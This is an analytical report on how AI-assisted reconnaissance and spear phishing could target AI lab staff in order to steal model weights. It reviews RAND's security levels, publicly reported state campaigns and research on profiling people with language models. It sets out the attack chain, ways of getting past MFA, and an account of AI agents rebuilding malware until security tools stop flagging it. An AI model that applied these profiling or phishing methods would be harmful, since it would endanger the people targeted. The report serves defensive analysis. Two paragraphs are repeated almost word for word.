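# AI-scaled reconnaissance and social engineering against AI lab staff and suppliers

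## How could deceiving one person lead to stolen model weights?

Social engineering means getting into a system by deceiving a person who has access to it. Criminals use it to steal money, and governments use it to spy. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For them, the worst result of social engineering would be the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

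A model's weights are the internal numbers that a lab adjusts during training, as it runs huge quantities of data through the model until the output is good. They are stored in files some terabytes in size. The standard reference on protecting them is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for which RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Spending has grown since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market filing, put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, though that money also has to cover serving customers.

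A thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. This makes stolen weights attractive to a state that is behind in AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability" because the new owner can run the model and retrain it for other purposes without doing any research. A lab can monitor how customers use its service and cut off those who abuse it, but it can't monitor, cut off or recall a copy on someone else's machines.

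The know-how behind a model is also worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that it can be worth more than any single model, because it carries over to the next one. Someone can leak know-how in a conversation, but a terabyte of weights is too much to recite, so a spy who wants the weights has to get access to the computers that hold them.

### Who can reach the weights

More people than one might expect have access that could help an attacker steal model weights, though fewer than work at the lab. Researchers run experiments on trained models. Infrastructure engineers look after the storage, the computing clusters and often the encryption keys. IT support staff may never open a weight file, but they can typically reset a colleague's password or register a new device, which is nearly as useful to an impostor as direct access. An executive's account may have little technical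 access, but people respond quickly to requests in an executive's name. Some contractors and vendors also have their own logins.

RAND's interviewees said that even in well-layered systems, certain people in operations or legal departments hold "break glass" access, meaning emergency or compliance rights that bypass the usual defences and sometimes include every relevant encryption key. RAND was particularly concerned about these people because some of their departments are not technically minded and so make easier targets.

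Experts disagree about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts held that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the lost productivity. Actual practice may be looser than either group would like. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Where that is true, an attacker who deceives a researcher needs very few further steps to reach the weights. Some labs have started to separate their most sensitive teams from other staff. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents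 need approval to visit.

Lab staff are easy to find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people, and AI research is unusually public. Papers list their authors, and technical reports on large models sometimes group credits by team. Public code repositories show who wrote each change, often with an email address. Engineers keep their professional profiles up to date because recruiters read them, and researchers give talks to build a reputation. A lab that suppressed all this would have trouble hiring. However, public sources mostly don't show which of the people who worked on a model can still open its files.

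### From a message to a theft

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get someone to click, log in or take some other action. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. The pretext is the invented story that gives the target a reason to comply, for example that a supplier has changed its billing system. Initial access is the attacker's first foothold, such as one account or laptop.

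In this invented example, a foreign intelligence service wants a lab's newest model and targets an engineer called Mara.

The service begins with open-source reconnaissance, the collection of information about targets from public sources. It learns from Mara's profile that she works on storage systems and confirms this from a conference talk. This helps only if her access matches her job title. It may not, because she may have changed teams, or the lab may follow the principle of least privilege, which limits each account to what its owner's work requires. If the service guesses wrong at this point, it loses little because it can pick someone else.

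Mara then receives a deceptive message with a pretext that fits what she is doing that week. The message has to get past the lab's email filters, and she has to believe it. She usually also has to do more than open a link, such as type in a password, approve a login or run a file. Even then, she could end the operation if she became suspicious an hour later and called the security team.

Once she types in her password, the service still needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone, if the lab uses multifactor authentication. RAND counts this among the most basic security measures and says that slightly more advanced social engineering gets past its most common forms. Hardware security keys are much harder to get past. If the service gets past the second check too, and nobody questions a login from an unfamiliar device, it has initial access.

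At this stage the intruder probably has Mara's email, her chat history and some internal documents. That is already a serious breach, and it may be all that a spy seeking know-how wants. The weights are stored elsewhere, so to get closer to them the intruder looks for further sources of access, such as a password in a document, an access key left in code, or a colleague who will answer a question from "Mara". The ride-hailing company Uber was breached in a similar way in 2022. As RAND recounts it, the attacker used social engineering to obtain an employee's credentials and get past an authentication app, then entered the console of Uber's own security software and ran code on further machines. At the lab, this stage works only if someone has left usable credentials within reach, the networks are not well separated, and monitoring misses unusual activity on the account. The intruder also has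 to learn quickly, and without asking too many questions, how an unfamiliar company stores its most valuable files.

To reach the weights, an attacker needs an account with the right permissions or a mistake by the lab that makes permissions irrelevant, such as keeping a second, less protected copy. Even complete control of Mara's account may not be enough. A lab can require two-party authorisation, which means a second person must approve any sensitive action. It can also give researchers a software interface that lets them use the model without reading the weights themselves.

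The last step is to copy the files out, and here their size helps the defender. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. If the lab caps outgoing traffic from the weight servers at one megabit per second, the same terabyte takes about three months. The intruder has to stay hidden throughout, because a copy with large gaps will not run properly. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them cheap and very effective, while others thought them useless and severely disruptive to legitimate work.

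Many steps therefore separate a click from a theft. If each of these six stages succeeded half the time, one attempt in 64 would end with stolen weights. That figure is only an illustration. The later stages at a careful lab are surely harder than that, which lowers the odds of any single attempt. But early failures have few consequences, so the service can try many people like Mara until one of them yields an account, whereas a failure near the weights is likely to raise an alarm. Language models help most directly with the early stages, where they can find people, write to them and imitate voices they trust, but these abilities don't reduce the terabyte of data that has to be copied out.

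Long chains of this kind have succeeded elsewhere. In one of RAND's examples, attackers in 2015 began with spear phishing, harvested credentials from a Ukrainian power company's account management system, and gained control of part of the country's grid.

### How RAND ranks the attackers

How far an attacker gets along the chain depends heavily on resources. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by what they can spend on a single operation. It pairs each class with the security level (SL1 to SL5) that a system would need to withstand it. The experts also estimated each class's chance of success with 38 methods of attack, including social engineering.

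| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it | Estimated chance that social engineering succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | 40–60% |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 60–80% |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Over 80% |
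| OC4: standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Over 80% |
| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading cyber power | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Over 80% |

Social engineering scores at least as high as every other method in all five classes. For an amateur, only attacking software that hasn't been updated and using exposed credentials score as high. The experts also disagreed less about digital attacks of this sort than about wiretaps, break-ins or bribery.

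The percentages are rounded expert judgments rather than measurements. They apply to an average technology company with only SL1 protection, which a frontier lab ought to exceed. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain, but a foothold on a random device with no useful permissions does not count. An 80 percent chance of successful social engineering is therefore very different from an 80 percent chance of theft. RAND also flagged social engineering as a method that could change very rapidly, and said that language models were already automating spear phishing.

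Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it, and most of the measures added apply late in Mara's story. SL1 includes basic staff training and multifactor authentication. SL2 requires weights to be kept only on servers, so a lab with weights on laptops would not meet it. It also includes measures such as hardware security keys for sensitive access. SL3 reduces the number of people with access, makes the interfaces resistant to copying and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave and requires four layers. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection except when the model is in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the level into concrete requirements, builds directly on RAND's definition.

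SL3 matters most for deception because it is the first level with serious defences against insiders. RAND notes that measures against disloyal employees also work against outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. I think it is most useful to treat Mara's case as close to an attack by a hostile insider, because once the service controls her account, the defences that matter are the ones that would have stopped Mara herself.

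Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it, and most of the added measures address later steps in Mara's story. SL1 includes basic staff training and multifactor authentication. SL2 requires weights to be kept only on servers, not laptops, along with measures such as hardware security keys for sensitive access. SL3 cuts the number of people with access to the weights, makes the interfaces they use resistant to copying, and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection except when the model is in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Work on it continues, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which takes the term from RAND, is a first attempt to turn the level into concrete requirements.

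SL3 matters most for deception because it is the first level with serious protections against insiders. RAND notes that measures against disloyal employees also work against outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. Once the service controls Mara's account, the lab faces something close to a hostile insider, so it needs defences that would stop Mara herself from stealing the weights.

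*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that discusses incidents at Anthropic in 2026, places the frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, their defences are adequate against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff, but one level below what is needed to stop a routine operation by a major intelligence service. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year.

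RAND's 2026 report keeps the five attacker classes unchanged. It covers know-how, so its ratings do not transfer directly to weights, but the 20 experts behind it again judged social engineering feasible even for amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such attacks succeed mainly through human and process failures and require little technical skill. RAND defined the classes by people, months and dollars, based on how much skill money could buy in 2024. Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, expects in his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. If so, a $10,000 operation will achieve more than the table assumes.

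## Have states used AI to deceive people at AI labs yet?

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows a state using AI to deceive the staff of a frontier lab. Hackers linked to China have sent deceptive emails to people who work on AI, but there is little sign that they used AI to do it. Iranian, North Korean and Russian groups have used AI to prepare or run deception, but against governments, defence companies and other targets outside the labs. One group, SweetSpecter, has both sent deceptive emails to lab staff and used AI to prepare or run deception, though nobody has shown that it used AI on those staff.

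### Deceptive emails to people in AI

In May 2024, someone with a free email account wrote to fewer than ten people about an AI tool, asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel", and attached a compressed file. Opening its contents would have installed SugarGh0st RAT (remote access trojan), malware that lets an outsider record keystrokes and copy files. The email-security company Proofpoint disclosed the campaign in its *Security Brief*. It found that all the recipients appeared to be directly connected to one leading US AI organisation, which it did not name.

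The malware was a customised version of an old tool that Chinese-speaking attackers commonly use, and Proofpoint did not consider the attack technically sophisticated. The attackers put their effort into choosing recipients. In the few SugarGh0st campaigns Proofpoint had seen, almost all the recipients' addresses appeared to be publicly available.

Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It inferred this from the recipients' jobs and the subject of the email, since it could not see what the attackers would have taken. It also cited a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about US plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. The timing is weak evidence, because Proofpoint lists the malicious file as first seen that same day, so the attackers had probably prepared it before the story appeared.

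The link to the Chinese state is also weaker than most accounts suggest. Traces of language in the malware pointed to Chinese-speaking operators, and Proofpoint said it had no further evidence for this. Cisco Talos, the security-research team that first described SugarGh0st in 2023, later gave the name SneakyChef to the group behind the attacks it had tracked, but naming the group doesn't establish who it works for.

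In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based in China, had emailed its employees. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed support, and the attachments carried malware called SugarGh0st. OpenAI said its security controls stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

This was very probably the campaign that Proofpoint had already described. Proofpoint's working name for the attackers was UNK_SweetSpecter, the malware matches, and the file in Proofpoint's evidence was called "some problems", which fits a message from a customer with a complaint. If so, OpenAI's account adds that the emails failed, an outcome missing from Proofpoint's account.

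OpenAI also supplied the only known link between this group and AI. It attributed a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to SweetSpecter, whose users had sought help with reconnaissance, software flaws and code. A few of their requests concerned deception, such as asking what subjects would interest government employees and asking for variations on a job-recruitment message they had already written. OpenAI did not report any requests about its own staff, or any sign that a model had written the emails to them. The support-request pretext was simple enough that a person could have written it in a few minutes.

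The campaign reported in October 2026 targeted people near the labs. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) was the first public report on TA419, a China-aligned espionage group. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) says the group had been trying to steal logins from think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. In February 2026 the group impersonated a senior Anthropic employee in an email to a think-tank analyst who worked on AI policy. The email asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) connects this request to a public debate on the subject.

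In July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The emails invited people to join a made-up advisory committee on AI policy, or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls. The first emails contained no malicious links. The group sent one only to people who replied, who by then had accepted the sender as genuine.

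The link led to a relay attack, in which a fake login page passes the victim's password and one-time code to the real site as the victim types them. The real site then issues a session token, which keeps the user logged in, and the attackers' software was built to capture that token. A one-time code from a phone doesn't protect against this attack, because the victim enters it on the fake page along with the password.

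According to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), Reuters identified one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler received an invitation from someone posing as Parker. He thought it "felt slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field and discovered that the sender was an impostor. The real Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message. Nobody has said publicly whether any of the remaining targets gave up a login.

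Proofpoint saw fewer than ten targets, at a handful of organisations. The targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy, and Proofpoint concluded that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The campaign is therefore poor evidence that anyone was trying to steal model weights. It also shows that a lab employee can be useful to spies without being deceived, since a recognisable name is enough. An intruder in a policy expert's mailbox may also find correspondence with people at the labs, and could continue those conversations from the expert's real account.

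Mascellino and AsiaOne don't mention TA419 using AI, and the technique doesn't require it, since a group with fewer than ten targets can easily write its own emails. A US House committee said that Chinese state-linked hackers had impersonated Congressman John Moolenaar in a similar way in 2025.

Also in October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in a case over a hidden recorder. There are no reports that the case involved AI deception.

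### How states have used AI to deceive other targets

AI companies can see what attackers ask a model to do, which email-security companies usually can't. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how government-backed hackers used Google's Gemini models in the last quarter of 2025.

The clearest example of social engineering comes from APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government. It used Gemini to look for official email addresses at particular organisations, and to research potential business partners so that it had a credible pretext for an approach. The group also gave the model a target's biography and had it devise a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. It used Gemini to translate text and to explain phrases that a foreigner might not understand.

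All of this is preparation. The people running the operation had already chosen whom to deceive and found the biography. Google did not report whether they used the resulting persona on anyone, or whether it worked.

A North Korean group, UNC2970, researched its targets using methods that would transfer easily to an AI lab. The group poses as corporate recruiters and mainly targets the defence industry. It used Gemini to profile valuable targets, look up major cybersecurity and defence companies, and map their technical jobs and salaries. Google remarked that such searches are hard to distinguish from ordinary professional research, so a model that refused them would also refuse many honest job-seekers.

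Google could link a group's AI-assisted searches for people to later attacks only in some cases. The clearest link involves UNC6418, a group Google has not attributed to any government. It used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The link is weaker for Temp.HEX, a China-based group that used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details on individuals, including some in Pakistan. Google did not see the group attack anyone as a direct result, but its campaign included similar targets in Pakistan shortly afterwards.

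Google also described "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over several messages before the attacker sends anything harmful. TA419's method fits this description well, since it sent a harmless invitation and waited for a reply before sending a link. But Google presented the technique as something models make possible and did not attribute it to APT42 or any other named group. People used this kind of deception long before language models existed, so the resemblance is not evidence that TA419 used one.

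In February, Google had seen no state group achieve a breakthrough capability with AI, and no evidence that the autonomous agents advertised by criminals were being used in real attacks. But the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the most detailed example so far. It describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude for espionage. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's targets included Ukrainian and other European government bodies, embassies, think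 tanks, drone companies and people connected to US foreign policy.

GTG-20006 used AI at every stage of its operations:

- **Choosing recipients.** AI gathered information from public sources and built target lists for phishing. It also identified which email and remote-access systems the target organisations used.
- **Setting up the deception.** Automated workflows researched and registered web domains, configured the servers behind the phishing, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins.
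- **Getting in.** The main technique was a form of device code phishing, which tricks a user into approving, on a genuine login page, a sign-in that the attacker started.
- **Working inside.** AI ran commands on victims' systems, harvested credentials and moved through networks under the operators' direction. It then extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.
- **Staying undetected.** When a security product flagged the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer did.

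The human operators still designed the campaign. In the phishing work, they stepped in mainly to refine the instructions that drove the workflows. Anthropic says that across the operations in its report, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen material. Those decisions need knowledge that a model may not have, such as what the service's superiors currently want to know. They also take far less time than writing to hundreds of people or setting up servers.

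Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance or live attacks. The group phished Microsoft 365 accounts to take mail records from at least eight of them, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also bulk-copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

The group also broke into at least three vendors that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it had prepared fake prompts to trick them into installing malware. It then combined guest records with data from guests' devices to choose further targets. AI researchers often stay in hotels in large numbers during conferences, though Anthropic reported no such targeting of them.

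It is much harder to say how much of this success was due to AI. Anthropic did not report how many people received the phishing messages, how many fell for them, or how the same group had fared without Claude. Midnight Blizzard was already very capable. The US government blamed the same Russian service for the SolarWinds operation of 2020, which reached several federal agencies before today's language models existed. The case is good evidence that AI can do much of the labour in a state phishing operation, but Anthropic's account does not establish whether the messages became more convincing.

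### Where the two records meet

| Case | Were people in AI targeted? | Did AI help with deception? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Yes, OpenAI staff | The group sought such help from ChatGPT, but nobody has linked this to the emails to OpenAI | Filters stopped the emails to corporate inboxes |
| TA419, 2026 | Yes, AI policy experts outside the labs | None reported | One target saw through it; the rest unknown |
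| APT42, late 2025 | None reported | Yes, in finding contacts and devising pretexts | Unknown |
| GTG-20006, 2025–2026 | No lab staff reported | Yes, from target lists to sending emails | Mail stolen from at least eight organisations |

The closest case is SweetSpecter, a group that targeted a lab's staff and also used a model for social engineering. It may well have done both in the same operation, but OpenAI described the group's ChatGPT activity as work on other subjects, and the group did not necessarily use the model in every operation.

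GTG-20006 is a close case because it was a state-linked group that used AI to help steal advanced technology from private companies, which is roughly what labs fear. Anthropic noted the group's particular interest in firmware for drone control and AI vision. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and which suppliers it depended on. However, Anthropic does not say that the group used deception to get the kit. A frontier model's weights are also much harder to steal than a software kit, because of the access limits and file size that protect Mara's employer.

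A workflow that builds a target list for a defence ministry could build one for a lab, so no technical obstacle explains why the two records don't overlap. Proofpoint saw fewer than ten recipients in each of the two known campaigns against people in AI, and a more likely explanation is that spies have had little need for AI in campaigns this small. A few competent officers can research and write to ten people by hand, and a small campaign is less likely to be noticed. AI would help more if a service wanted to approach a thousand employees, each with a different pretext, but nobody has publicly documented such a campaign against a lab.

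States may also have had easier ways to get what they wanted. Google observed no direct attacks on frontier models by the state groups it tracked during 2025. It did see frequent attempts at distillation, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which it attributed to private companies and researchers around the world. One such campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. Distillation produces an imitation of a model rather than its weights, but it does not require deceiving an employee. Google's finding about state groups covers only attacks on models that its own analysts could see, not phishing emails to the people who work on them.

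### How much can silence prove?

The public record includes only the attempts that somebody caught. Spies try to keep successful operations secret, and the techniques described here help them do so. After a successful relay attack, for example, the intruder holds a valid session on a real account, and the victim may remember nothing unusual except a document that wouldn't open.

For an AI-assisted campaign against a lab to become public knowledge, people have to notice it, find out that AI was involved, and publish what they found. Detecting the AI is often the hardest part. A recipient can't reliably tell whether a model wrote a well-written email. Most of the firm evidence comes from AI companies' own logs, and a spy agency that runs a downloadable model on its own computers leaves no logs with those companies.

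Suppose, for illustration, that each state campaign using AI to deceive people at AI labs has a one in ten chance of becoming public, with the role of AI included. If states had run ten campaigns, there would be a 35 percent chance of hearing about none of them (0.9¹⁰). If they had run fifty, the chance would fall to about half a percent. At those odds, the lack of public cases is strong evidence against fifty campaigns but weak evidence against ten. If only one campaign in a hundred became public, there would be a 60 percent chance of hearing about none even after fifty. The real odds are unknown, and a service that hides one campaign well will probably hide the next one too, which makes the lack of public cases weaker evidence still.

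Publication is also slow. TA419 had been active for about a year and a half before anyone published a report on it, and OpenAI disclosed the SweetSpecter emails about five months after Proofpoint described the May campaign. The lack of published cases from the second half of 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence that none occurred than the lack of published cases from 2024. Attackers' use of AI was growing so quickly by May 2026 that one would most expect to find such cases in the second half of that year.

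Companies don't always disclose what they find, either. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. OpenAI had told its employees but not the public, so the breach stayed private for more than a year. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

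Even so, the lack of reported cases is some evidence against such campaigns. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all search their logs for state hackers, and they have an obvious interest in spotting anyone who uses their models to research their own employees. They would probably have noticed a careless or very large campaign on their services, but they could have missed a small, careful operation or one that used a model outside their control.

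### How far can the companies' reports be relied on?

Nearly everything known about these operations comes from companies with a commercial interest in what they report. Proofpoint sells protection against phishing. Anthropic and Google want to show that they police their models, and Anthropic's account includes the reassuring detail that its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, played no part in the cyber operations it found. These interests don't make the findings false, but they influence which ones the companies publish. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical, so its report can establish that something has happened but not how often.

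The volume of press coverage can also mislead. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) relayed Proofpoint's findings about the May 2024 emails, but its headline suggests a much larger campaign than one with fewer than ten recipients. Several articles about TA419 likewise rest on one Proofpoint report. Reuters added its own evidence by finding Engler and speaking to Parker. That confirms the impersonation, but neither of them could establish who was behind it.

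Some claims in these reports are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Malware and web addresses are the easiest. Proofpoint published technical identifiers that other analysts could compare with their own, and Cisco Talos had described the same malware months earlier. Anthropic's account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks matches a method that Microsoft had described in July 2026. Researchers with no product to sell sometimes document the same activity. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes a long phishing campaign in which attackers impersonated known people to target Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists. It notes that Proofpoint had documented the same infrastructure.

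Attribution to a government is less certain. Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. China has long denied conducting cyberespionage. Because the targets were part of the case for linking the campaign to China, it is partly circular to cite the campaign as proof that China is interested in AI policy. Anthropic warns that AI has made technical sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an attack, since lone operators can now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. Investigators will have to rely more on other clues, such as infrastructure, language and targets.

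Claims about the use of AI are the hardest to check, because only the provider holds the full logs. Evidence from victims is rare, but ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, reported some in its coverage of China-linked spies who posed as reporters. One target, a man named Hung, declined to click on a suspicious link. A few weeks later, the same supposed reporter asked him about religious organisations in Taiwan and the White House's national security strategy. ICIJ's clues to the deception included ChatGPT links and messages that arrived mostly during office hours in Taiwan's and China's time zones.

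An AI company's logs are good evidence of what an attacker asked for and what the model did, but not of how much the model helped. They rarely show what the attacker would have managed without it, and they may not show how the victims responded. Microsoft (2026) describes a group, Jasper Sleet, that uses AI to get hired and then misuses its access, but a list of the tasks AI performed isn't enough to tell how many of the jobs depended on it. Measuring how much AI helped takes an experiment in which people receive messages from both human and machine authors.

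## How does a language model map a lab's people and suppliers?

A language model maps a lab much as an intelligence analyst would with a search engine and a spreadsheet. The work has six steps: find names and addresses, gather public pages, decide which pages concern the same person, summarise them in a profile, link people to teams, projects and vendors, and rank everyone by the access they probably have. In simple systems, an ordinary program runs the searches and the model only reads the results. In more capable ones, the model works as an agent, choosing each new search based on what it has already found.

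Researchers have used real people to test the steps up to building a profile. They have done much less research on ranking people by their access, the step that matters most to someone who wants model weights.

### Finding people and gathering pages

An analyst builds a staff list by copying names out of papers, talks and code histories, then looks for each person's address. This is slow for a company with thousands of employees. A program can collect the same pages quickly, and a model can pick out names even when the pages have different layouts.

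Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the largest test of what a web search finds about an organization's employees, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They worked with a German university, searched the web for each employee's email address and kept the first five results. They found public information about 4,010 of 7,741 employees, or 51.8 percent. They used only models that ran on their own hardware, as a careful attacker would.

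The share could be higher or lower at an AI lab. Unlike universities, most labs don't publish staff pages, so an engineer's work address may not appear online. But Czybik and colleagues searched only for the address, and they skipped sites such as LinkedIn that are harder to copy automatically. Searching for a name together with an employer would find many more lab staff, but also more strangers who share their names.

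How much a spy service needs to gather depends on what it wants to know. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) measured how much each further post added, using 3,268 posts from 200 randomly chosen public Instagram accounts. One measure was entropy, scaled so that accounts of different sizes could be compared. Entropy is higher when a text's words are more varied and less predictable. The scaled entropy rose steeply over the first three posts and flattened after the fifth, and by the tenth each new post added less than 0.01. The paper concluded that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts per person.

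That is enough to find a hobby or a recent trip to mention in an email. It may not be enough to map someone's contacts, because each further post added 0.4 to 0.8 new names of people, places, organisations and the like. A service looking for a target's colleagues would have reason to keep reading, and the extra reading costs very little with a model.

### Deciding which pages concern the same person

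Many people share a name, so an analyst has to compare employers, fields, cities and dates before concluding that a page is about the right person. A model can make the same comparison in seconds.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent the researchers built to profile volunteers recruited around universities. The agent usually stopped searching after two to five sources. The researchers judged 88 percent of its profiles accurate and useful. Another 8 percent described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 percent described someone else. The sample was only about 50 profiles.

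The agent also started with each volunteer's affiliation and field, which the volunteers had stated when they signed up. An attacker who starts from a lab's list of authors has similar information, since the list gives the employer and often the field. When given only addresses, the smaller models that Czybik and colleagues used sometimes combined two people with similar names into one. Their system reduced this risk by giving more weight to pages that contained the target's exact address.

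Models can also match records using much weaker clues than a name. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 40 anonymised search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006, excluding any in which people searched for their own names. The agent inferred a rough job, location and set of interests from each history, then searched professional directories and institutions' websites for people who matched. It named 10 people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. The researchers had picked these 40 from about 1.6 million histories for their repeated mentions of the same places, jobs or interests, so the agent would identify far fewer people from typical histories.

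In a separate test on constructed records, Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 tasks that did not ask it to identify anyone, but it still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. This makes it harder for AI companies to prevent identification by having their models refuse requests to identify people. Heiding and colleagues met no refusals when they asked models to do reconnaissance in 2024.

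### What a profile costs and how often it is wrong

The most thorough profiles come from *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. The agent sometimes went beyond web searches, for example by inferring a person's time zone from the record of their code changes. The researchers also compared agents with professional investigators on intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and locations.

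Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, reports that three investigators in that comparison answered 55 percent of 88 questions about seven volunteers. The agent matched them for $16 per volunteer and reached 78 percent for $70. The investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, which they might do in an ordinary case.

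| Study | Result for each person | Human effort | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Short profile from up to five web pages | 5 minutes of research | Under $0.03, including an email |
| Heiding and colleagues | Profile covering work, interests and colleagues | 23 minutes of research | About $0.04, including an email |
| Paleka and colleagues, questions | Answers to 55% of the questions | About 4 hours, $284 | $16 |
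| Paleka and colleagues, dossiers | About 12,800 words and 12 photographs | 30 hours | About $100 |

The figures for human effort are rough. Czybik and colleagues set the five-minute limit themselves, Heiding and colleagues timed only four profiles, and the 30-hour figure is the median guess of volunteers who read their own dossiers.

Even so, the difference is large enough to change what a spy service can attempt. Automated full dossiers on everyone at a 5,000-person lab would cost about $500,000. Compiling them by hand, at 30 hours each, would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 person-years. RAND's OC4 attacker, with $10 million and 100 specialists for a year, could easily afford the automated dossiers, but doing the work by hand would occupy three-quarters of its specialists. In practice, a service working by hand would have profiled only a few dozen promising people and missed anyone whose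 importance showed up only in the details.

The dossiers contain mistakes. In one case, the agent took a Facebook page for a pet cat to be the profile of a volunteer's sister. According to Antipov, almost 97 percent of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossier, although a close check of 20 dossiers found that only about 3 percent of the claims were false. Both figures can be right because the dossiers are long. A dossier with 100 claims, each with a 3 percent chance of being false, has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one false claim.

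Most such errors would not hinder an attacker, who needs only one or two details for a convincing pretext. An out-of-date job is more serious because the whole pretext may depend on it. The experiments offer only indirect evidence of how common out-of-date jobs are. Czybik and colleagues could not check beforehand which addresses were still active, and they could confirm delivery of only 89.5 percent of their emails. The rate was 96 percent for people sent emails based on automated profiles, which suggests that people with a public presence were less likely to have left.

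A model may also invent details when it turns a profile into a message. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found eight or nine distinct names of people, places and other things in a typical user's posts, but 17 to 50 in the emails that models wrote from them. Only one or two real details carried over, and the models made up most of the rest. An invented festival may go unnoticed, but an engineer will notice a colleague who doesn't exist. Gathering more information doesn't necessarily help. In the university experiment, the longest profiles led to less specific emails and fewer clicks.

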